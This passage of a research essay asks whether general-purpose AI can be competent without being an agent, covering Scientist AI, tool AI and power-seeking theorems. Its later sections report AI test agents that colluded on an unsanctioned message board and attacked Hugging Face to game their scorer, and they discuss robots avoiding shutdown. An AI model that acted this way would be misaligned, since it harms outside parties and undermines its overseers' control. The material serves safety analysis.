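Critics on LessWrong made related objections. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines problems with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* contends that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion because, for example, a long attempt may be a symptom of uncertainty rather than a cause of inconsistent answers.

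The idea that more intelligent systems are less coherent comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's earlier post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). A commenter objected that the post rates a thermostat as extremely coherent, although a thermostat appears to pursue a goal only in a narrow range of conditions and no longer appears to if its heater is rewired.

*The Hot Mess of AI* is therefore good evidence that the tested models often fail unpredictably on long tasks. It does not show that they lack goals, and it did not test for hidden ones. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had well-defined targets, and that a badly specified training objective could make consistent errors dominate as models improve.

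### Performance in unfamiliar environments

Recent test results make it harder to explain language models as collections of familiar answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules and the aim by playing. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported a best score of 0.37% for a leading AI model, and its revision the following month gave 0.50%.

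Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, gave that model 30.16%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every provider | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with context management designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

A harness is the scaffold that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, so the higher score shows how much a harness can contribute, not progress over time. With the same model, better management of what stayed in its prompt removed nearly all of the remaining errors.

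A lookup table of moves for known games could not do this, because it would have no entries for a new game. The system must gather information about each game as it plays and use it to choose later moves. This information might range from a full model of the rules to a few notes about which actions have worked. General heuristics for exploring, such as trying each control and recording what changes, might also work well in small games. Developers may have trained their models on similar games since March, which would make such heuristics more effective.

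METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

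A 50% success rate is far from reliable. If the chance of failure were the same in every minute of work, a system with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person 14 minutes or less. Failures are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the calculation shows why a long horizon doesn't mean that people can safely leave tasks of that length to the system.

Models can become more error-incoherent while companies compete to extend these horizons, though one commenter on RobertM's post found this hard to see. Error-incoherence is only the share of a model's error that is due to variance, so it can rise while that error shrinks. If a model's total error falls from 50% to 10% while the share due to variance rises from 40% to 80%, the error due to variance still falls from 20% to 8%.

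Success on long tasks supports Soares's prediction that systems which complete such tasks will keep returning to a target despite obstacles. It is weaker evidence of a planner inside the network, because the written reasoning and the scaffold can keep track of the target, record progress and trigger another attempt. To find out what each part contributes, researchers could keep the model fixed and remove the stored notes, retries or written reasoning one at a time. They could also change a rule halfway through a game and see whether the system adjusts all the affected moves at once, as the robot with a planner did when the wall moved, or corrects them one by one.

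## Can general-purpose AI be built without making an agent?

Researchers have proposed several ways to make AI useful for almost any task without making it an agent. Most of these designs still need goals and planning, but leave them to people or ordinary software. An arrangement that can complete a long task, such as finding a new drug, may therefore have agent structure as a whole even if no AI system inside it does.

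### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores several routes and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that differ in one instruction. Both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would do best by some measure. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that whenever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out.

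Such a tool, like a car's satellite navigation, has full agent structure. Its competence comes from the same parts as an agent's, and the design removes only the ability to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) made a similar point in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He expected a tool that plans and an agent to be much more alike inside than outside. He also listed four parts of the tool that Karnofsky had not explained: how it works out what the user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it finds a good plan without checking every possible one, and how it explains the plan.

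A tool's recommendations can be hard to explain. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could make the tool prefer plans that users find easy to understand, but then it would be choosing its output partly for its effect on the user. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* answers that a tool would tend to separate its search for an answer from how it presents the answer. For example, a route finder can rank routes by time and display them all in the same format, regardless of how the driver reacts.

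Finding an answer is hard to separate from wording it in a neural network that learns to do both at the same time. If people reward the answers they like, training may favour persuasive wording along with good advice. Advice is easier to separate from action, because in a scaffold the model only writes requests and the software carries them out. Removing the software's tools therefore leaves something close to Karnofsky's design.

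*Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty. The AI is one of its user's most powerful resources, so the best plan for an ambitious goal may be to let the AI act by itself. The tool would only display this plan, and the user could reject it, but a user who cared a great deal about the goal might accept it.

### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed replacing a single general agent with many specialised services. He set out the reasoning in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop in January 2019. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks. As AI takes over more of those tasks, existing services can help develop better services, including new ones for jobs that no service yet performs. Drexler therefore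 counts automated service development as general intelligence, although no single service has to be general.

In Drexler's proposal, the system's competence comes from its specialists and from the process that produces more of them. Some services may have no planner, while others plan within a narrow job. For example, a service that designs circuits might compare layouts. The design has no central component that keeps a goal for the whole system and plans how to achieve it. Drexler did not expect agents to disappear. The EA Forum entry on his proposal quotes him describing them as "a class of service-providing products" rather than a necessary engine of progress.

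The weak point is coordinating the services. Suppose a health ministry asks for a way to reduce deaths from malaria. Someone or something has to divide this request into jobs, decide what counts as success in each, and respond when one fails. If people do this, their time limits how much the services can accomplish. If another service does it, that service is planning the whole project toward a goal the ministry supplied.

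Four years after the report, Drexler thought that its model of AI development still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. One language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, so different services no longer need different networks, but a company can still run the same network as many short, separate jobs. Drexler has also clarified that he does not dismiss worries about agents, writing in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

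### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues described a design that removes goals as well as actions. Their Scientist AI would answer questions by giving probabilities. Its theory generator would propose theories that could explain the available data. (The paper calls this part the world model, but that term has had a narrower meaning so far.) Its inference machine would then weigh the theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

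Each theory consists of statements about causes and effects. Its weight depends on how well it predicts the data and how simple it is, since each extra bit in its description halves its prior probability (its probability before considering the data).

Suppose two theories could explain how a compound kills a bacterium. Theory A gives the experimental results a probability of 0.1. Theory B gives them a probability of 0.4 but takes three more bits to describe, so its prior probability is an eighth of A's. The relative weights are 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 for A and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for B, which makes A twice as probable as B. If A implies a 3% chance that the compound damages the liver and B implies a 60% chance, the inference machine should answer

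2/3 × 0.03 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.22

A system that adopted only the more probable theory would put the risk at 3%.

A real question might involve too many theories to add up like this, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to estimate the weighted average. It can answer quickly because most of the computation happens during training. For a hard question, it can take longer and generate explanations before answering.

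### How Scientist AI would learn

A theory can be much simpler than its consequences, and the training plan relies on this. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but strong play requires a large network. The equations of physics are also short, but using them to predict how a molecule behaves can take enormous computing power. Bengio's team therefore expects to need relatively little real data to find good theories. The theory generator could then produce as many artificial examples as computing power allows for the inference machine to learn from.

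The team's preferred training method uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a score. Many other methods can converge on a single high-scoring theory. A well-trained generative flow network would produce both theories in the example, A twice as often as B.

People make mistakes, lie and describe what they want, so the training data would record that someone wrote a sentence without treating the sentence as true. The theory generator would then have to explain why the person wrote it, for example because it is true or because the person wanted to mislead. An ordinary language model learns to write what such an author would write, whereas Scientist AI should estimate whether the sentence is true.

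Much of this remains unproven. When Bengio's team described the design, researchers had used these methods only for short theories in particular domains. The generator could also miss a good theory because it cannot check every possible one. The team planned to first adapt an existing language model to estimate risks, and later train a full Scientist AI from scratch.

### Why its designers say it has no goals

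Bengio's team calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that learns to predict whether patients recover has no such preference if training penalises every error by the same rule, but it would have one if its designers gave recoveries twice as much weight.

The team gives three reasons to expect that Scientist AI won't acquire preferences about the world. Its training data are fixed, so it can improve its score only by changing its own parameters. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan. Each question has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose between correct answers based on their effects.

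The last reason fails when an answer influences what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but if a published forecast puts the chance above 50%, savers will withdraw their money and the chance will rise to 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be accurate. The team proposes asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has one answer here, 10%, but in other cases the answer might become inaccurate once people reacted to it.

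The team also argues that a theory with a hidden goal would need a longer description. Ten extra bits would reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. This argument is reasonable if the goal has to be described from scratch. But any good theory of human behaviour already has to describe people who plan and pursue goals, and describing a hidden goal might reuse much of that material and add little length. The team acknowledges that this possibility needs more research.

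In terms of the agent structure problem, Scientist AI has an unusually explicit world model. It ranks theories by probability rather than outcomes by desirability, so it has no value representation. It also has no planner as long as it only answers questions.

A non-agentic AI system takes on some agent structure if it designs experiments. Bengio's team proposes an experiment generator that favours experiments whose results would best distinguish between competing theories. People would carry out the experiments. To train the generator, a program samples possible experiments, predicts their results and scores each one by how much information it would provide. That process has a planner and a narrow value representation, in which more information is better. The team recognises that such a system might favour tampering with its sources of information, and wants to exclude those plans from the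 ones the system considers.

### What LawZero has published

TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in June 2025 that Bengio had launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop Scientist AI. LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (January 2026), he said he was very convinced that developers could build AI without hidden goals.

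*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which LawZero published in July, gives a formal argument that general-purpose AI can be built without making an agent. Its design has a Predictor that estimates probabilities and an Explainer that suggests statements relevant to a question. For example, when someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might suggest the outline of a proof. The Predictor can then assess the steps and give a more confident answer.

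LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls its main requirement consequence invariance. This means that training must never favour one Predictor over another because of what happened after people used its answers. The paper explains that if the larger system has to search the web or use other tools, separate code that people can inspect handles this.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause harm above a set level even if a filter withheld the answers the Predictor rated as too risky. To get past the filter, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible Predictors do this and that nothing in consequence-invariant training favours those few.

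How convincing this is depends on whether errors arise independently. If serious harm required 20 particular errors, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 occurring would be 1 in 10^20. But if a single flaw caused all of them, the probability could be as high as 1 in 10. The theorem assumes that coordinated errors are rare. Bengio and colleagues give further arguments for this assumption, but measurements on trained networks would be stronger evidence.

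The result also covers only hidden goals that arise inside the Predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build with the Predictor as a component. The paper sets out requirements for a method of converting ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but it does not give a finished method.

On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating Scientist AI's main components at scale. Scientist AI is still in development, so the paper and the announcement provide little evidence about whether it could match the competence of existing models.

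### The argument that agents will win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that tool AIs will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. People usually want a result more than they want advice. A traveller would rather arrive without driving than get excellent directions, and a company that waits for a person to approve every step will be slower than one that doesn't. If human decisions take half the time of each trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading.

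The size of this advantage depends on the task. In a laboratory where each round of tests takes a week, an hour of human review takes up about 0.6% of the cycle, so removing it would hardly matter. If robots cut the tests to ten minutes, the same hour would take up 86% of the cycle, and a laboratory that skipped the review would work seven times as fast.

Gwern's second argument is that agency improves pure prediction, because a system learns more when it can choose its own data. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest effective dose of a drug, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and every test shows clearly whether a dose works. After 1,000 tests at random doses, they would know the dose to within about 2 milligrams on average. If they always tested the midpoint of the remaining range, they would reach the same precision in only nine tests.

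Gwern extends this reasoning to almost every part of machine learning. A network can do better by choosing which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and even how to design its successor. There is also a simple argument that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose to just answer questions. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

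These are good reasons to expect the best predictors to make choices, but not all choices require agent structure. For example, "always test the midpoint" is a fixed rule that doesn't rank outcomes. A network can also concentrate on one part of a picture without preferring any state of the world. When useful information has to come from outside the computer, a tool can recommend an experiment for a person to carry out, as Karnofsky suggested for data collection. This keeps most of the statistical benefit but adds the delay that Gwern's economic argument describes.

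Both sides cite AlphaGo, a program that surpassed the best human Go players. Gwern emphasises that its networks first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats these games as artificial data that a program generated from known rules, which is how Scientist AI would learn. Both accounts are accurate, but the games were useful because the players were getting better at winning. Gwern argues that random positions would have been far less useful. Scientist AI would likewise have to select promising theories and examples, so its training would involve some of the choices Gwern describes, though only inside the computer.

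### Protein structures and the market for agents

AlphaFold is a strong example of excellent prediction without an agent. Google DeepMind's system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Bengio's team cites it as the best-known specialised AI system to have advanced science. It learned largely from structures that scientists had already measured, and it did not have to choose or run experiments.

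AlphaFold is weaker evidence about general-purpose AI, however. Scientists had spent decades choosing proteins to study and measuring their shapes, so people had already done the data collection that Gwern would give to an agent. AlphaFold also answers the same question for every protein, but a system for research in general would face many questions for which nobody has collected such data. AlphaFold's network also uses attention, which concentrates on relevant parts of the input and which Gwern counts among the benefits of agency.

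The market has moved as Gwern expected. TIME reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees. In January 2026, according to Infobae, Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still committed to autonomous agents because of the prospect of immediate profits and lower costs. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also points to user demand and argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents.

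Science is moving in the same direction. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems that work with automated laboratories, proposing hypotheses, designing and running experiments, processing the results and starting again.

All this supports Gwern's economic argument more than the argument about intelligence. A company may prefer an agent because it saves labour, even if a non-agent would answer its questions equally well.

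### Three ways to find a drug candidate

Suppose a laboratory is looking for a compound that kills a bacterium without harming human cells. It has a library of a million molecules and enough money to test 500.

It could use a tool of the kind Gwern describes, which has learned from past results to predict whether a molecule will work. The tool estimates how likely each molecule is to kill the bacterium and how likely it is to be toxic. A chemist decides how to balance the two, chooses 100 molecules to test and uses the results to plan the next round. The tool provides part of a world model, and the chemist supplies the goal and the planning.

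The laboratory could instead use a set of services. One proposes molecules, two others predict their effectiveness and toxicity, a fourth works out how to make them, and a fifth controls the laboratory's robots. A manager that passed work between the services would have the goal and the plan, but a short program could replace it. The program would request 1,000 molecules, score them, have the best ten made and tested, add the results to the data, and repeat until a molecule passed the tests.

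The program might use this score, where w determines how much toxicity matters:

score = chance of being effective − w × chance of being toxic

Suppose molecule A has a 60% chance of being effective and a 20% chance of being toxic, while B has chances of 40% and 5%. With w = 1, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.35, so the program tests A first. With the same predictions but w = 3, A scores 0 and B scores 0.25, so it tests B first.

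The arrangement as a whole has all three parts of agent structure, although none of the services represents the goal of finding a drug. It predicts outcomes, compares candidates and ranks them before it acts, and its value representation is the formula and the rule for when to stop. A program could use Scientist AI's probabilities in the same way. Bengio's team accepts that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then acting on the answers.

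In the third arrangement, the laboratory gives an agent the goal and the budget. The agent might resemble Albert, an experimental "AI scientist" that ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, built to discover laws. In Albert, an Explorer makes the first observations, a Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a Director chooses which hypothesis to test next. In the drug search, the Director would read the latest results and could redirect the work. Albert consists of several parts, as the services do, but it differs from them in how freely it can revise its plan.

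Suppose the best molecules work in a dish but break down in the stomach. The chemist would notice and add a test for stability. The fixed program would keep recommending the same kind of molecule, because its formula doesn't include stability. The agent could add the test itself, or it could decide that an injection is acceptable, which the laboratory might not want.

| | Tool and chemist | Services run by a fixed program | Agent |
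|---|---|---|---|
| Where the goal is | In the chemist's mind | In the formula and stopping rule | In the instruction, as the agent interprets it |
| What does the planning | The chemist, using the tool's predictions | The program, by a fixed procedure | The agent |
| Response to the stability problem | The chemist adds a test | None until someone changes the program | The agent can add a test or change the plan |
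| Agent structure in the whole | Yes, mostly in the chemist | Yes, in a narrow form | Yes |

In principle, the laboratory could do without this structure by testing molecules at random until one passed. If ten of the million were suitable, this would take about 90,000 tests on average, and a laboratory limited to 500 tests would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. Because the number of tests is limited, some part of the system has to predict which molecules are worth testing and choose between them.

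## Would a competent non-agent be safer?

A competent system without agent structure would probably be safer than an agent in one respect, because it would be less likely to keep pursuing a goal when circumstances changed. It could still do serious harm if people misused it, if it failed in unfamiliar situations, or if ordinary software turned it into an agent. Some theorems also suggest that a policy can tend to seek power whatever its internal structure.

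### Why agent structure might be dangerous

Dovetail starts from the premise that agents are much more dangerous than other AI systems. According to Dovetail's *Agent*, the danger comes from anything that strongly pushes the world towards particular outcomes and would do so in a wide variety of environments. *Behavior versus structure* connects this danger to a system's internals. A system that behaves like an agent on tested inputs may not do so on others, but if it has agent structure, it will pursue its goal on untested inputs too.

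Suppose two warehouse robots take parcels to a loading bay, and both pass every test. One plans its routes with a map, and the other follows stored moves. A manager then locks the door to the bay because of a gas leak. The robot following stored moves stops at the door. The robot with the map finds another route through the offices and delivers the parcel to the bay despite the gas.

Persistence also makes safeguards less effective. Suppose three safeguards stand between a system and serious harm, and each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past any one of them. A system that runs into each safeguard once by accident has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. A system that is trying to get through and can make 50 attempts at each succeeds about 98% of the time.

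Dovetail concludes that a system with reliably high performance and no agent structure would be less dangerous. A formal understanding of such systems could give people the confidence to build them and could reduce the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI system safe. It would also weaken the economic incentive to build dangerous systems. A proof that competent non-agents exist would not bring these benefits by itself, because someone would still have to find a design and train it at a competitive price.

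The argument also has a gap, because a reliably competent policy must do well across the whole environment class, including environments nobody has tried. If the class includes warehouses with locked doors, a competent non-agent must get around locked doors. Its safety advantage is therefore limited to environments outside the class and to goals other than the one the test measures, and it shrinks as the class widens.

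### Seeking power without a planner

Many AI safety researchers expect capable systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) proves a version of this claim without assuming anything about how a policy works internally.

Suppose a technician comes to switch off an office robot. The robot can allow this or avoid the technician, and if it stays on, it can spend the day either delivering post or cleaning. There are three possible endings, and the robot's reward depends only on which one it reaches. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the endings in six ways:

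| Switched off | Delivering post | Cleaning | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Allow the shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Allow the shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, and the same is true for any three different rewards. If the robot could choose between 99 tasks, staying on would be best in 99% of cases. "Most" reward functions in the theorem means that, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

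Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average reward the best policy can obtain. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. Staying on has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the larger of two such rewards. They extend the argument to larger environments and conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown when it is a state with no way out. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player that survives can still reach thousands of endings, instead of the single immediate one that comes from touching a ghost.

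An optimal policy for the office robot could be a planner or a table with two entries, one for the technician and one for the choice of task. The table avoids shutdown under the same reward functions as the planner, so removing agent structure does not remove this tendency.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the policy doesn't have to be optimal either. Its result requires the process that produces the decisions to be retargetable. In the simplest case, this means that one fixed rearrangement of the process's settings reverses every decision that favours the smaller set of options. For example, if a reward function leads the robot to allow the shutdown, swapping the rewards for "switched off" and "cleaning" makes it stay on. The settings need not be rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the setting is a number from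 1 to 6, and the rule chooses death only if the number is 1.

Retargetability often comes with competence. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure from a series of rooms. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no change in the rewards could send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms will stay in the first room if a key there is worth more than a sword in a later one, and will leave if their values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

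The tendency to survive appears when rewards depend on where the player ends up, not just on its first move. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the reward depends only on the first move, at least four times as many arrangements of rewards favour the other moves as favour the ladder, so the player tends to die. A developer worried about these theorems might therefore get more protection from changing what the system is rewarded for in training than from removing a planner. For example, a program scored only on how accurately it predicts tomorrow's rain gains nothing by staying on.

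### Do the theorems apply to trained systems?

The original theorem covers optimal policies in environments with a finite number of fully observable states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function instead of an arbitrary one. Turner and Tadepalli add that a reward function is not necessarily the trained system's goal. Rewards change a network's parameters during training, but the network may not pursue reward in new situations.

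In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. He argues that the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgment. He also thinks they treat AI systems as capable of overpowering humanity but not of understanding why they shouldn't.

In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can never leave once it enters. In the office robot's case, three such states would make five possible endings, and 60% of the arrangements would then favour going with the technician. If the counting argument is sound, designers have an easy way to make most systems harmless.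 But if a sensible system would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, we can predict little about its behaviour from the number of states.

Thorstad also denies that rearranging a system's rewards shows what the system could easily have been like. He uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but there are many other crimes he could commit against her, so most rearrangements of his values favour a crime. This does not mean that he could easily have been a criminal. Similarly, training might reliably produce a system that accepts shutdown even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist.

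These are good objections to using the theorems to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The count would be informative only if training made the arrangements about equally likely, and nobody has shown that it does. The theorems also don't establish how far a system would go to gain power. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Turner and colleagues accept that they don't formally understand when policies that seek power in their sense would take it from others.

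However, the objections don't show that a competent non-agent would be safer. If training did select a policy that avoids shutdown, the policy would do so whether it was a planner or a lookup table.

Another argument that AI systems could seek power does depend on their internal structure. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that highly capable systems could learn internally represented goals, keep pursuing them outside the situations they were trained on, and seek power to achieve them. A system with no value representation would avoid this danger. Removing agent structure therefore protects against goals that arise inside the system, but not against harmful behaviour that training directly rewards.

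### Misuse and mistakes

Things without agent structure can have enormous effects. A commenter on Wentworth's post about the agent-like structure problem gave the examples of a nuclear bomb and a virus that leaves a large population coughing, neither of which plans anything. An AI system that accurately answered every question about biology could help someone design such a virus, and the person would supply the goal.

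People can misuse agents too, and an agent can do more of the work for them. Someone with only a predictor's advice still has to obtain materials and carry out each step, which requires skill and gives others a chance to notice. To prevent misuse of Scientist AI, Bengio proposes a filter that withholds risky answers, but it only works if whoever runs the system leaves it on.

A system can also cause harm by mistake. The room controller with late readings produced larger and larger temperature swings without any goal beyond the correct temperature. The same fault in a machine that controlled a patient's blood sugar could kill the patient. Dovetail's observation about structure is also a reason to doubt that non-agents are safer, because a planner with a good goal may cope with a new situation in which a set of stored responses would fail.

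The usual reply is that such mistakes are easier to stop, because a faulty controller does not hide its errors or resist being unplugged. This is reassuring if people have time to notice the problem, but less so if the harm is immediate or thousands of copies fail together.

More varied training may make mistakes rarer. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that a language model trained on most areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make this mistake, and that any current model can explain why hoarding the keys is wrong.

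Scientist AI averages its answers across theories, which could also help with unfamiliar questions, but only if at least one of those theories is close to the truth. For example, a doctor who is told that the risk of liver damage is 22% can order more tests, but might drop the matter if told it is 3%.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A predictor needs very little extra software to become part of an agent. Suppose it can answer the question "Which next step would most probably lead to this outcome?" A short program can ask that question, carry out the suggested step, record the result and ask again. The predictor is unchanged, but the combined system acts to bring about the outcome and tries again after setbacks.

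The combination is also easy to retarget, because changing the outcome in the question changes the outcome the program works toward. If the combination reliably achieves whichever outcome somebody names, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem may apply to it, even though the predictor has no preferences.

Bengio's team would also use the predictor as a guardrail that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause serious harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. People can read and replace the goal, as they can with a scaffolded language model. But both protections depend on the people who build the loop, and they could leave out the guardrail.

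A predictor can also behave like an agent because it imitates one. A language model trained on human writing learns to continue the words of people who scheme, lie and protect themselves. If the model only produces text, someone has to act on a scheme before the scheme does any harm, but if software carries out the model's requests, the imitation has real effects. If one in 1,000 of the people it imitates would sabotage a project to avoid dismissal, a perfect imitator would attempt sabotage about ten times in 10,000 similar situations.

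Bengio replies that Scientist AI would assess a person's words instead of continuing them. Asked how likely an employee is to sabotage the project, it should answer "0.1%" and never imitate a saboteur. This prevents accidental imitation, but somebody could still ask for a saboteur's most likely next step and feed the answer to a loop that acts on it, so the two problems are connected.

### The attack on Hugging Face

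In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of what they did. Each agent was a language model that could reason in writing and use tools, much like the agents that companies deploy, so none of them was a competent non-agent.

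OpenAI had given the agents computer security exercises and meant to isolate them from one another. Some exercises were accidentally impossible. Agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

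This is strong evidence that current systems can pursue a goal in harmful ways that nobody intended. Nobody had told the agents to attack a company, but they were trying to obtain a score and kept looking for other ways to get it when the obvious ones failed. METR also reports that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

That last finding weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons. The July attack shows that a system can recognise a limit and still cross it, so a model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it will act. But the attack was far from an attempt to disempower humanity, and it does not establish the much stronger claim that Thorstad disputes.

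The incident does not show which internal structure was responsible. METR's main evidence was the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning. This evidence does not show how the networks computed each step, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

Several explanations fit this record. Reinforcement learning might have given the networks a lasting preference for high scores. It might instead have taught them many habits, such as "if the task looks impossible, examine the scorer", with the assigned task as their only goal. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information. This counts against a simple drive to maximise their own scores, but it could reflect a shared goal or just a habit of following instructions on the board.

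Some of the planning also happened between agents. One agent coordinated much of the work, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The message board stored results for other agents to use. A researcher who examined only one network might therefore miss some of the structure that made the attack possible.

Redwood Research, which had a researcher on the investigation, says the agreed scope was the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find the causes of such incidents. With that access, researchers could change the assigned goal or remove the message board and see which behaviour persisted. They would also need access to the networks'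 activations to test for an internal planner.

### What performance tests could show

Without a theorem about structure, a performance test supports only a statistical conclusion. If a developer runs a system on 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and sees no dangerous action, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous actions on such tasks is below about 1 in 1,000. If customers then run the system on a million such tasks a day, it could still take up to about 1,000 dangerous actions a day. The test also gives no guarantee about other kinds of task.

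The kind of theorem Altair hoped for in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) would let a developer infer a system's minimum degree of agent structure from its size and performance scores. A regulator could then require closer inspection of every system whose minimum exceeded some limit. For a language model in a scaffold, the size would have to include the scaffold's software and stored notes, because the scores measure the whole combination.

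A high score would show that a system was partly an agent, but a low score would not show that it lacked agent structure, since an agent can have a poor model of the world or deliberately do badly. A high score also would not show what the system valued. For example, a system that succeeded in mazes with red doors might be looking for doors or for red things.

A disproof would be better news for anyone who wants to build a competent non-agent, but it would make performance tests less informative:

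| | If competence requires agent structure | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A high score implies | At least a certain degree of agent structure | Nothing certain about agent structure |
| A low score implies | Nothing certain about agent structure | Nothing certain about agent structure |
| Inspection must find | What the system values, and where it represents this | Whether the system is an agent, and if so, what it values |

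Even if competent non-agents exist, training might still produce agents most of the time. A developer who claimed to have built a non-agent would need evidence about the system's design, training and internal workings to support the claim.

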